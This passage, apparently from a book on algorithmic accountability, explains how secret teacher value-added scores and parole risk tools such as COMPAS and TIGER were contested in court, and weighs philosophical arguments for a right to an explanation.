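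Suppose that over three years a teacher had 75 pupils, who scored 4 points below their predictions on average. Part of the gap may be her doing and part may be bad luck. SAS allows for luck with *shrinkage*, which means that the model treats every teacher as average until there is enough data to show otherwise. In a simplified version,

estimate = average gap × τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of pupils, τ is the typical spread of teachers' true effects, and σ is the typical spread of pupils' results for all other reasons. If τ is 3 points and σ is 15, the fraction is 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75, and the estimate is −3 instead of −4. With only 25 pupils the fraction would be 0.5 and the estimate −2.

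Each estimate has a *standard error*, which indicates how far it is likely to be from the truth. In this example the standard error is √(9 × 0.25), or 1.5 points, for 75 pupils and about 2.1 points for 25. Houston based its ratings on the Teacher Gain Index, which is the estimate divided by its standard error:

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
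| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

The teacher with 75 pupils has an index of exactly −2, so she is rated "below", on the border with "well below". An estimate of −3.02 would give an index of −2.01, which is "well below", and an estimate of −2.98 would give −1.99, which is "below". One of her 75 pupils scoring four points higher would be enough to move her from the first estimate to the second. If she had taught only 25 pupils, with the same average gap, her index would have been −0.94 and her rating "no detectable difference".

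EVAAS also ties each teacher's score to the scores of others. Expected growth is usually the average across the state, so everybody's results help to set it. The second main model, for tests that pupils take every year, adds a more direct link:

score = average for the subject, grade and year + effects of this year's and all earlier teachers + ε

The model weights each teacher's effect by the share of the pupil's teaching that she claimed. Suppose a fourth-grade class scores 5 points above average, and the model estimates that the pupils' third-grade teacher contributed 3 of those points. Ignoring shrinkage, that leaves 2 for the fourth-grade teacher. If someone corrects the third-grade teacher's records and her effect falls to 1, the fourth-grade teacher's effect rises to 4, even though her own records haven't changed. Because classes mix from year to year, the correction can change other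 teachers' effects too.

### The Houston lawsuit

Houston's school district used EVAAS for high-stakes decisions earlier and more heavily than most districts. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012) report in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)* that the district declined to renew 221 teachers' contracts in spring 2011. A union official estimated that more than 100 of them had received letters citing their pupils' lack of progress. The district did not answer the researchers' request for the actual number.

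The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith set out the facts in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores an official reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20% to 25% of them left each year.

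The district gave teachers an overview of value-added measurement, a general description of EVAAS and instructions for reading their reports. Each teacher also received a list of the pupils linked to her, with the percentage of their teaching that counted as hers. She could spot a wrong name on the list, but she couldn't work out how much the error had changed her score. The judge quoted a witness who said that teachers who tried to reproduce their scores were "not going to come up with the same answers."

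Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and an expert witness for the teachers, had far more access to the computer code than any of them, but he could not reproduce the scores either. The district did not check the scores it received from SAS or pay anyone else to do so.

According to Rothstein's testimony, which the district did not rebut, checking a score was impossible partly because the value-added equations were secret. SAS has published general equations in a 2016 paper, but they would not have been enough. According to that paper, there is no single EVAAS model, and the details depend on the tests and on local preferences. Anyone repeating the calculation would also need the code, the rules for awkward cases such as missing tests, and the scores of every pupil in the comparison.

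The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct them. It explained in its FAQ that changing one teacher's information would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that this had "the potential to change all other teachers' reports". The judge thought the effect on other teachers' reports was a worse problem than the cost. If one teacher's wrong score could alter everyone else's, a teacher could not be sure of her own score without access to the data behind all of them.

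The closest precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the men could not have them tested again. The appeals court held that they were entitled to test the evidence for themselves. A description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director were not an adequate substitute. Smith thought that Houston's teachers were in the same position, and in one respect had a stronger case, because nobody seriously disputes that a urine test can detect drugs, while experts do dispute whether EVAAS measures effectiveness. (That last point is about validity, although Smith made it while discussing verification.)

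The district also argued that teachers did not need to reproduce their scores to the last decimal place, but Smith pointed out that a hundredth of a point could change a rating. Finally, the district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about Eric Loomis's COMPAS score, but Smith found it hard to believe that a Houston hearing officer could freely ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

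A public agency that adopts a secret method cannot use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse for violating its employees' rights. Smith accepted that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business. The proper remedy was to overturn the policy, which did not require SAS to publish its secrets.

The district had asked for summary judgment, which would have defeated the teachers' claims without a trial. Smith denied the request on the claim of *procedural due process*, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. His ruling allowed the teachers to take that claim to trial but did not decide whether they should win.

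The teachers' other claims failed, including one that the system denied them equal protection. They argued that the scores were biased and unstable, and so had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers, but the constitutional test of rationality is very lenient. Smith cited a Tennessee judge's examples of what would fail it, such as rating a teacher by the test scores of pupils in Arizona or by whether the local baseball team had a winning season. Governments may use what Smith called "blunt tools". The teachers also argued that the system was too vague to tell them how to avoid dismissal, but they knew that a low score could get them dismissed, and a rule can be clear even when it is unfair or prone to error.

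The case never went to trial. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district settled in October 2017. It agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal.

### A score that fell from 14 to 1

A year before the Houston ruling, a New York judge struck down a teacher's score although no one had shown that the state miscalculated it. Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck. New York's growth model, which was not EVAAS, gave her 14 points out of 20 for the 2012–13 school year, and the state rated her "effective". The next year she got 1 point and the state rated her "ineffective", but the year after that her score was back near 14.

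Her pupils did well by ordinary standards. In the year of the low score, 61.1% met the state's English standards and 72.2% met its maths standards, compared with a state average of 31%. New York replied that she was confusing achievement with growth, since the model compared her pupils' progress with that of pupils who had started from similar scores. By that measure, 26 of her 32 pupils did worse than similar pupils. Colleen Galligan, a lawyer for the state, made a stronger claim in the New York State School Boards Association's *L.I. teacher's lawsuit on evaluation rating is microcosm of issues* (2015), saying that they did worse than 98% of similar pupils.

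Both sides could be right about the figures, because children who already score near the top of a test have little room to improve. One of Lederman's pupils scored in the 100th percentile in maths in third grade. The next year the child got 64 questions right and two wrong. That result was below the model's prediction and gave Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100.

In *Matter of Lederman v King*, McDonough (2016) ruled that her score was arbitrary and capricious, which in New York law means that it was made without a sound basis in reason or regard to the facts. He cited evidence that such models were biased against teachers with very high- or low-scoring pupils, the effect of her small class, and the state's failure to explain her score's fall from 14 to 1. He gave most weight to the model's use of fixed percentages. Every year it placed 7% of teachers in the top category, 77% in the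 second, 9% in the third and 7% in the lowest, however much pupils across the state had improved.

The state's best evidence against bias came from the 100 teachers whose pupils' earlier scores were closest to those of Lederman's pupils. The model rated 5 of these teachers highly effective, 80 effective, 12 developing and 3 ineffective, so they did about as well as teachers in general. This suggests that teachers of strong pupils could still get good ratings, but McDonough said the figures weren't detailed enough for him to assess.

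Luck alone can produce large swings in a teacher's score. In the invented example, with 25 pupils per teacher each year, luck contributes as much variance to the average gaps as the differences between teachers do. The correlation between teachers' gaps in one year and the next would therefore be only 0.5, even if no teacher got better or worse. Rothstein, who also gave evidence for Lederman, said that reliable results depended on averaging several years. In the example, the correlation between separate three-year averages would be 0.75.

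McDonough did not strike down the whole system, because New York had already suspended the use of these scores for employment decisions until after the 2018–19 school year and created a way to appeal. Education Week (2016) reported that his ruling was apparently the first in which a court sided with a teacher over evaluation methods. A court in New Mexico went further in one respect. According to Amrein-Beardsley, in *New Mexico’s Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston’s Precedent-Setting Ruling*, it suspended all consequences of teachers' value-added scores until the state could show that the system was reliable, valid and fair.

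### What full disclosure would leave open

Suppose SAS had given Rothstein every line of code and every pupil's record, and he had calculated the same index for a Houston teacher as the company had, −2.01. She would then know that the arithmetic was right, but not whether her pupils had fallen behind because of her teaching, something else, or chance.

Rothstein devised a simple test of value-added models in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect how much her pupils gained in fourth grade, yet standard models appeared to find such effects. A likely reason is that schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random, and the models do not fully correct for the differences between classes.

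The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found evidence in favour of value-added scores in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, a study that SAS recommends to school districts. They followed pupils into adulthood and found that those whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more. In related work published in 2014, they found that when teachers changed schools, test scores rose or fell roughly as the teachers' value-added scores predicted. These results would be hard to explain if value-added scores mostly reflected which pupils a teacher happened to get.

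Despite their authors' dispute, the two sets of findings can be reconciled, because scores can be informative about teachers on average and still be badly wrong about one of them. Rothstein could not verify the EVAAS scores, but when the district's lawyers questioned him, he agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" that they were correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

Linda Darling-Hammond, an education professor at Stanford who gave evidence for Lederman, said that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. Their effects can still be measured. In the invented example, teachers account for about 4% of the variation that earlier tests leave unexplained, but it takes a lot of pupils to separate that 4% from the rest.

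Real ratings also appear unstable. Carol Burris, a school principal who was another of Lederman's witnesses, reported that about a third of New York's teachers moved a whole rating category from one year to the next. In Scarsdale, a suburb of New York City, the share of teachers rated ineffective rose from none to 19% in a single year. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins cite a Houston survey in which 46% of teachers who had moved to another grade said their rating had switched between ineffective and effective. These figures need some caution because the first two come from one side in a lawsuit and the third relies on what teachers remembered. Amrein-Beardsley was also an expert witness for dismissed teachers. Some of the changes could also be real, since a teacher may be better with older children.

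Another way to assess validity is to compare the scores with supervisors' classroom observations. In the same survey, 55% of teachers said that the two did not match. But a match would not be evidence of validity if supervisors had adjusted their ratings to fit the scores. Houston's teachers alleged that the district required this. The district denied it, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open.

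Disclosure can still help researchers study validity. Vosters, Guarino and Wooldridge (2018) tested one of the EVAAS models on simulated data, using different ways of assigning pupils to teachers. In a simulation, researchers set each teacher's true effect, so they can compare it with the model's estimate, which nobody can do for a real teacher. Such a study shows how large the model's errors tend to be and when they occur, but not whether a particular teacher's score is wrong.

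Even a valid score wouldn't necessarily make evaluation worthwhile. *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (2026) reports that teacher evaluation produced meaningful gains in pupils' achievement in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, DC, but little or none in 44 state systems and Houston. It attributes the weak results to how most places carried out the policy, not to its design. The comparison covers evaluation systems as a whole, so it doesn't show what value-added scores contributed.

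### Where the scores are used now

For a decade, states have been dropping the requirement that teacher evaluations include some measure of pupils' growth. The number of states with this requirement rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, then fell to 34 by 2019, according to Education Week (2019). More recently, the National Council on Teacher Quality's *Teacher Evaluation* counted 21 states without the requirement, which leaves 29 with it. Illinois is set to leave that group after its legislature voted in May 2025 to end the mandate, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores* (2025). A 2024 law allows New York's districts to drop test scores from evaluations, according to Gifford's *New York Decouples Student Standardized Test Scores From Teacher Evaluations*.

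Fewer than 29 states use value-added models to evaluate teachers, because growth measures also include simpler methods and tests that districts choose themselves. *Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025) adds that some states use growth models to hold schools accountable or to find pupils who need help.

Some current uses, such as Utah's merit award, affect extra pay rather than dismissal. Texas compares statewide EVAAS results with the ratings that districts submit for its teacher incentive programme, and SAS (2024) has published a description of the model and the rules for handling data. Houston's teachers had less information than this, but a teacher would still need other people's records to repeat the calculation. She might also have a weaker legal claim to those records. Smith's ruling depended on teachers' constitutional interest in keeping their jobs, and a federal court in Tennessee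 had held in 2016 that teachers there had no constitutional interest in a bonus.

Houston adopted a new Teacher Excellence System in March 2025. Community Impact (2025) reported that instruction quality makes up 45% of a teacher's evaluation, pupils' outcomes 35%, and planning and professionalism 15%. Good Reason Houston, an advocacy group that supports the system, says that almost all the outcome measures assess a teacher's individual contribution to pupils' growth. Value-added models aim to measure the same thing, but the group's description doesn't establish which formula the district uses. The ratings for 2024–25 still came from the old system, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD Superintendent Mike Miles touts retention rate among high performing teachers* (2025).

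The new system also has target percentages, like the ones McDonough objected to. Texas Scorecard's *Houston ISD Board Votes for New Teacher Excellence System* lists targets for seven levels, from 3% of teachers rated unsatisfactory to 3% in the highest category. If the district holds to these targets, a teacher's rating will depend partly on how her colleagues do, so she will not be able to check it from her own results alone. McDonough's decision came from a New York trial court and does not bind Texas courts, and Smith's lenient view of rationality suggests that a federal challenge on this ground would be difficult. The union had some success on another point in 2025, when a county judge stopped the district from basing certain state-funded raises on performance ratings. The judge did so because the state had not approved the evaluation system, according to Texas AFT's *Houston Federation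 of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute*.

AI systems have begun to score lessons directly, at least in research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a study that used machine learning to rate 92 German maths lessons on 18 indicators, such as classroom management and clarity, and found it surprisingly reliable for some of them. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025) reports models that agree with human experts more closely than earlier ones did across 25 aspects of teaching. It also questions how stable the scores are and how well they match what pupils learn, the same two doubts that teachers raised about value-added scores.

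Most of the tools in schools have a more modest role. *A Homegrown AI Coach Critiques Teachers on Their Lessons. How It’s Working* (Klein, 2026) describes LessonLens, a program that critiques lesson recordings uploaded by teachers in a district near Seattle. *Edthena Launches AI-Powered Classroom Observation Tool* (THE Journal, 2025) covers a product that turns a principal's notes on a lesson into draft feedback, which the principal can edit. Neither tool sets an official rating by itself, but AI-written feedback can still end up in one. Government Technology reports that school leaders are using AI to write formal evaluations, largely without official policy. A teacher could check such an evaluation against the observer's notes, if the school kept them and let her see them.

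## Contesting a parole risk score

Houston's teachers could challenge their scores in court because the US Constitution protects their interest in keeping their jobs. Prisoners seeking parole are usually in a weaker position. Bialek (2025) explains in *A Realistic and Meaningful Opportunity for Release* that American courts tend to see parole as an "act of grace", so the right to a fair procedure often doesn't apply. States can also make refusals harder to challenge. When Michigan overhauled parole for people serving life, between 1993 and 2005, it ended their right to appeal a refusal and stopped requiring the board to give written reasons.

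A decision is *contestable* if the person it affects can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. For example, a prisoner can contest a decision by showing that a clerk miscounted his convictions. This differs from recourse, which he would have if he could lower his score by finishing a course.

Suppose the 45-year-old with a score of 67% wants to challenge his refusal. What he needs to know depends on his objection:

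| Objection | Example | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | No board ever revoked his parole | The answers on his form, and the formula or a way to rerun it |
| A weight is wrong | The tool exaggerates the effect of a revocation | The formula, and data on past cases |
| The score should not decide the matter | He has changed since his last conviction | The rule linking scores to outcomes, and a chance to present other evidence |

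### A wrong answer on the form

A prisoner can find errors in his risk assessment only if he can see the questions and his answers. In Kansas, officials used a tool called LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) to assess John Walls, who had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* reports that they gave him a cover page summarising his scores but refused to show him the questions, his answers or the points for each. The court then put him on a closely supervised kind of probation, generally meant for people at moderate or higher risk. An appeals court threw out the sentence because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of information he had not seen. His case concerned sentencing, though, and a prisoner asking for parole may not have the same right.

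Even with the form, he has to show that the error affected the board's decision. If a clerk wrongly recorded a revocation for the 45-year-old, correcting it lowers his score from 67% to 47.5%, which is below the cut-off. If the clerk counted one conviction too many, correcting it lowers the score only to 60%, and the board would still refuse him. Without the weights, he cannot tell whether correcting an error would change the decision.

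The agency could solve this by correcting the form and running the tool again, without revealing the formula. Houston's school district refused to do this for teachers, partly because one correction could change every teacher's score. With the invented parole tool, a correction would change only that applicant's score, because the weights stay the same from one applicant to the next.

The magazine Governing reports that Glenn Rodríguez sought parole in New York after serving 27 years for a crime he committed at 16. During the last 15 of those years, he had earned a college degree, qualified as a dog trainer and counselled young people at risk. The board refused him after COMPAS rated him high risk, but he eventually got the decision overturned. Governing calls this a feat of reverse engineering that few people could achieve. Calvin Alexander, who could not read the questions reporters sent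 him, would have had little hope of doing the same.

### The weight COMPAS gives to youth

A prisoner may be able to challenge a risk score even if every answer on the form is right. In March 2018, a group of New York prisoners sued the state's parole commissioners in *Flores v. Stanford*. The prisoners had all committed their crimes before turning 18 and were serving sentences that could last for life.

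These prisoners had a stronger claim to a fair procedure than most prisoners. In a series of decisions that began in 2005, the US Supreme Court held that children are less to blame than adults for the same crimes and more capable of change. Bialek reads those decisions to mean that nearly everyone sentenced for a crime committed as a child must have a realistic chance of release. The highest court in Massachusetts has gone further and required the state to provide some of these prisoners with a lawyer and money for experts at parole hearings. But few courts have recognised such rights, and some have held that the Supreme Court's decisions do not apply to parole.

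The prisoners argued that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had a high score for risk of felony violence, although his conviction dated from when he was 13. Northpointe's guide gives an example in which being younger, both now and at first arrest, sharply raises a man's violence score. The higher score could be a reasonable forecast but still a bad reason to keep him in prison, if the law treats his youth as a reason for leniency. To argue this in court, the prisoners needed to know how much weight COMPAS gave to age.

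In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models for two COMPAS scales, general and violent recidivism. The company also had to provide its *norm group* data, records from several jurisdictions that it used to build the models and interpret people's scores. Only eight named lawyers could see this material. They could not show it to the prisoners, discuss it with them or file it publicly.

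The lawyers needed an expert to understand the models, and they chose Cynthia Rudin. Rudin had said publicly that someone should put Northpointe out of business, and the company objected that letting her see the material would threaten its "very existence". Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). Rudin's remarks troubled McCarthy, but Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to keep the material secret. McCarthy allowed her to have paper copies, provided she did not copy them, destroyed her notes afterwards and used nothing from the material in her other research.

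Rudin had already spent years trying to work out the COMPAS formula without access to it. The ruling allowed her to see it if she told nobody outside the case. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at Berkeley, recommends such protective orders for criminal cases too. She told a panel that someone facing prison should have at least as much access to information as someone in a contract dispute. A protective order can give the prisoners in one lawsuit the information they need, but other prisoners with COMPAS scores learn nothing from it.

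The norm group data mattered because a formula that works for most prisoners may not work for people who went to prison as children. For example, problems with work count towards the COMPAS violence score, but someone who has been in prison since he was 15 has had little chance to hold an ordinary job. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation, made the same general argument in a court brief about another tool, LS/CMI, and saw no indication that the tool's developers had considered such prisoners.

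Still, a different weight for age would probably not have freed most of the men who sued. Northpointe pointed out that all the named plaintiffs except Delima had favourable scores when the board refused them parole. McCarthy replied that the way COMPAS treated youth could be unlawful whatever score each man had received. According to the prisoners' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), Carlos Flores's scores were all low, but the commissioners refused him ten times and released him after 37 years, although his minimum term was 21. They praised Lawrence Bartley's "overall low COMPAS score" and then found a reasonable probability that he would break the law again.

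Men like these might want the board to pay more attention to the score. Under New York's rules, as McCarthy described them in 2021, a board that refuses parole despite a favourable score has to name the scale it is departing from and give a reason specific to the prisoner. He can then challenge that reason even if he doesn't know the formula.

In 2019 Judge Vincent Briccetti dismissed some of the prisoners' claims and allowed others to proceed. He found only that these remaining claims were plausible, although WSHU's *NY state proposes new rule that could make parole easier* (2025) describes the decision as a ruling that the parole process was unconstitutional. In February 2023 the court told both sides to discuss a settlement, and by May they were in mediation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*.

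The case was still open in September 2025, more than seven years after it began. By then the state had proposed a rule requiring the board to give "great weight" to immaturity, an abusive home and incomplete adolescent brain development. Corrections officials said the rule would help settle the lawsuit. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) at New York University supported it, while Republican legislators said it favoured criminals over victims. As WSHU describes it, the proposal would change how commissioners weigh youth but would not change the COMPAS formula.

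### One factor among several

Eric Loomis also complained that he could not examine the COMPAS formula, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided his case based on how the judge had used the score. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

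Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody can challenge the scientific validity of a secret method. The court rejected his appeal in 2016, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score "if used properly with an awareness of the limitations and cautions". It also found that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

The Wisconsin court also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warnings must tell the judge, among other things, that the company keeps the weights secret and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals. The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't specify how much to discount the score or give the defendant any new information about his own.

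Brookings finds a paradox in the ruling. A judge seems to have no reason to use the score if the sentence must be the same without it, but if the score can change the sentence, it matters that the defendant cannot examine it. A score can still serve a purpose without changing the sentence, by making the judge more confident in it. But nobody could check whether that happened in Loomis's case, and the judge had listed the risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. A parole board could measure how much its scores affect decisions by having members record a provisional decision before they see the score, then counting how often they change it.

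### Louisiana's rule

In Louisiana, the TIGER score alone can now prevent a prisoner from getting a hearing. The state's corrections department replaced an older 13-question tool with TIGER in 2018. LSU reported that the old tool was right 62% of the time and rated the great majority of prisoners medium risk, so almost nobody got out. TIGER rated most prisoners low risk, and lawyers used favourable scores to argue for release. One such score helped Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence at 15, win parole in 2016, before the tool was in use across the state.

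LSU, whose researchers developed TIGER, says the tool is at least 80% accurate. About 42% of people on parole in Louisiana were returning to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58% of the time. If these figures are comparable, the old tool was barely better than that and TIGER is a real improvement. But up to one in five of TIGER's predictions could still be wrong, and the 80% figure doesn't show how many of those errors rated someone's risk too high.

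Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that the plan was to give the people with the highest risk the most counselling, therapy and job training. In 2024 the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August of that year. It also passed a separate law that made a low-risk rating a condition of seeking parole for most people already in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole.

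Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score cannot be the only cause, because the law also required a unanimous board vote and more years without a disciplinary offence. Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, also appointed five new people to the seven-member board.

Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores, or about 16 a month. Even if it would have released all of those prisoners, the cancellations would account for only about 16 of the 26 paroles lost each month. But the 70 do not include people who never got a hearing date, so the score's share of the lost paroles is unclear.

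Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make the system more efficient. He said unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. That weakens McMath's argument but does not refute it, since a board that hears fewer cases can still have a growing backlog. A better objection is that the board could have used the scores to decide whom to hear first. Low-risk prisoners would have been heard sooner, and the others would have waited longer without losing their chance at a hearing.

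The cases of Alonzo Allen and Calvin Alexander show what a hearing could add. Both men had moderate risk ratings and similar criminal records, mostly for drugs. On paper, Allen did not look safer than Alexander. He was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences, had twice had his parole revoked, and had been written up in prison for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But at his hearing in 2021, the warden told the board how hard Allen had worked to overcome his addiction. Allen had also kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence.

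Alexander had kept a clean disciplinary record, learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. He was nearly blind and used a wheelchair. But a parole violation from decades earlier, for drinking and staying out after curfew, counted heavily in his TIGER score. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible for parole. He had about five years left to serve, and no board would consider what he had done since his conviction.

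Alexander objects to the rule itself, so even a perfect calculation of his rating would not answer his complaint. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the rule may be unconstitutional. Legislatures cannot increase a punishment after the crime, and courts have traditionally regarded the chance of parole as part of the sentence. Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised the use of work history, also objects to counting drug convictions. She says Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people more often because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily.

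### Explanation without recourse

The 45-year-old can have a complete explanation of his score and still be unable to do anything about it. To reach the 50% cut-off, his log-odds have to fall from 0.7 to zero, and only his age can still lower them, by 0.04 a year:

0.7 / 0.04 = 17.5 years

If the board tells him that he would have passed without the revocation, that helps him only if the revocation is a mistake.

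TIGER seems to offer just as little recourse. Nearly all the factors ProPublica lists are from a prisoner's past, and none reflects what he has done in prison to change. In answers he dictated to a fellow prisoner, Alexander said people in prison had "lost hope in being able to do anything to reduce their time". Opponents of the law expect more violence in prisons as a result, since prisoners with a disqualifying rating can no longer earn a hearing through good behaviour.

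A tool could include factors that a prisoner can change. Suppose the invented formula subtracted 0.3 for each completed treatment programme. After three programmes the man's log-odds would be −0.2 and his score 45%, so he could pass within a few years. The developers would first have to check whether people who complete programmes reoffend less. Even if they do, this might be because motivated people are more likely to sign up. Once everyone knows that a certificate lowers the score, less motivated people will sign up too, and the certificate will become less predictive.

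A hearing gives a prisoner recourse even if the formula stays the same. Allen could not change his rating, but he could take classes and earn the warden's support, and the board could consider both.

### What a group's risk says about one man

A risk score is evidence about an individual, even though it cannot identify which members of a group will reoffend. If a parole board knew nothing about a man except the facts in the formula, a score of 67% would be a sensible estimate of his risk, and the board would be right to worry more about him than about someone with a score of 20%.

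The difficulty is that he belongs to many groups. Suppose that the records contain 100 people with the same score as his, and that 40 of them completed drug treatment in prison:

| | People | Rearrested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Did not complete it | 60 | 49 | 82% |
| Everyone with this score | 100 | 67 | 67% |

If the man completed treatment, he belongs both to a group with a rate of 67%, which is above the cut-off, and to one with a rate of 45%, which is below it. Both figures are correct, but the score leaves out his treatment, which the board would want to know about.

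A narrower group, such as men of his age who completed treatment and have a job waiting for them, would resemble him more closely but provide fewer past cases to learn from. Even with 40 people, the standard error of the 45% is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. With four people, the figure would be almost worthless. However the rate is calculated, someone has to decide which facts about a person should count, and under Louisiana's law the legislature has made that decision for everyone at once.

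One person's success after release is also weak evidence against a risk score, because the score describes a group's risk. Rodríguez says that if it had been up to COMPAS, he would still be in prison. Five years after his release, he had a senior job and had been promoted five times. His story is a good argument for giving people a hearing but, like Allen's, it doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. If 1,000 people each had a 40% risk of reoffending, about 600 would not reoffend, and a rule that kept all 1,000 in prison would keep those 600 there.

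Checking whether a moderate-risk rating is accurate requires the records of many people who received that rating and were released. Louisiana will now get those records mainly from people who leave prison without parole, often years after a parole board might have released them.

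## The right to an explanation, and the comparison with human decision-makers

Some philosophers think people like Calvin Alexander, who lost his parole hearing because of a score, have a moral right to an explanation whether or not the law recognises it. The European Union now gives some people a legal right to an explanation.

### Vredenburgh's argument

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an account of rights by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a right limits what powerful people may decide as they please. Such a limit has to protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and nobody should be able to reasonably reject its costs. Her argument has four premises:

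1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy* when they deal with powerful institutions they can't avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities: having a say in the rules, planning your behaviour to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these. He never learns what crime he is accused of, so he could not have planned to avoid it and cannot show that he is innocent.

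Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people a general description of the relevant rules, plus the main reasons for having them or facts about what people can do to satisfy them. Institutions don't have to describe every step that led to a decision. The invented parole board would have to disclose that it counts revocations and refuses everyone above 50%, and say why it does so. If prisoners who finish drug treatment are less likely to reoffend, and the board takes treatment into account, it would have to tell prisoners that too.

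Knowing the general rule a program follows can be enough for someone to find a mistake in their own case. The Australian government used a program that checked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of seasonal work, then claimed benefits for six months in which she earned nothing. The program would calculate her income as A$500 every fortnight, and might show that she owed money. After campaigners publicised the method, people could spot this mistake in their own cases.

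### Whether people could use the explanation

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubt that a right to explanation would do much good. They compare it with consent to privacy policies, which protects people much less than it appears to because hardly anyone reads the policy before ticking the box. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and those who understand one may have no power to change anything. Edwards and Veale call it a "transparency fallacy" to believe that such a right would put people in control.

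This doesn't undermine Vredenburgh's first premise, because people can have an interest in something they need help to pursue. A defendant who knows no law still has an interest in a fair trial. The second premise also stands, because opaque rules threaten people more when they have little time or expertise.

The third premise is more vulnerable. Vredenburgh defends it with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known anything was wrong. They would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant. But many applicants without a lawyer in the family might not have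 known what to do with that explanation.

Vredenburgh answers that institutions should also provide free experts and advocates, much as welfare systems assign caseworkers. That makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because experts cost money. She replies that an expert mostly needs to know about the institution, not the individual, so one expert can help many people. An expert who saw many cases could also notice patterns that no single applicant would.

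This brings her quite close to Edwards and Veale, who want regulators and campaign groups to examine whole systems instead of leaving individuals to challenge decisions one at a time. Both kinds of protection are needed because they catch different mistakes. An audit of thousands of TIGER scores might show that the tool exaggerates the risk of older prisoners, which no prisoner could tell from his own score. But it would probably miss a revocation that a clerk had entered in the wrong man's file. That man could recognise the mistake at once if someone told him that the revocation had counted towards his score.

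Vredenburgh admits that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal. Even an appeal might not have been enough for Alexander. His score depended heavily on a parole violation from decades before the 2024 law that made the score decisive, so no explanation could have let him plan his behaviour around that law at the time.

### Newer objections

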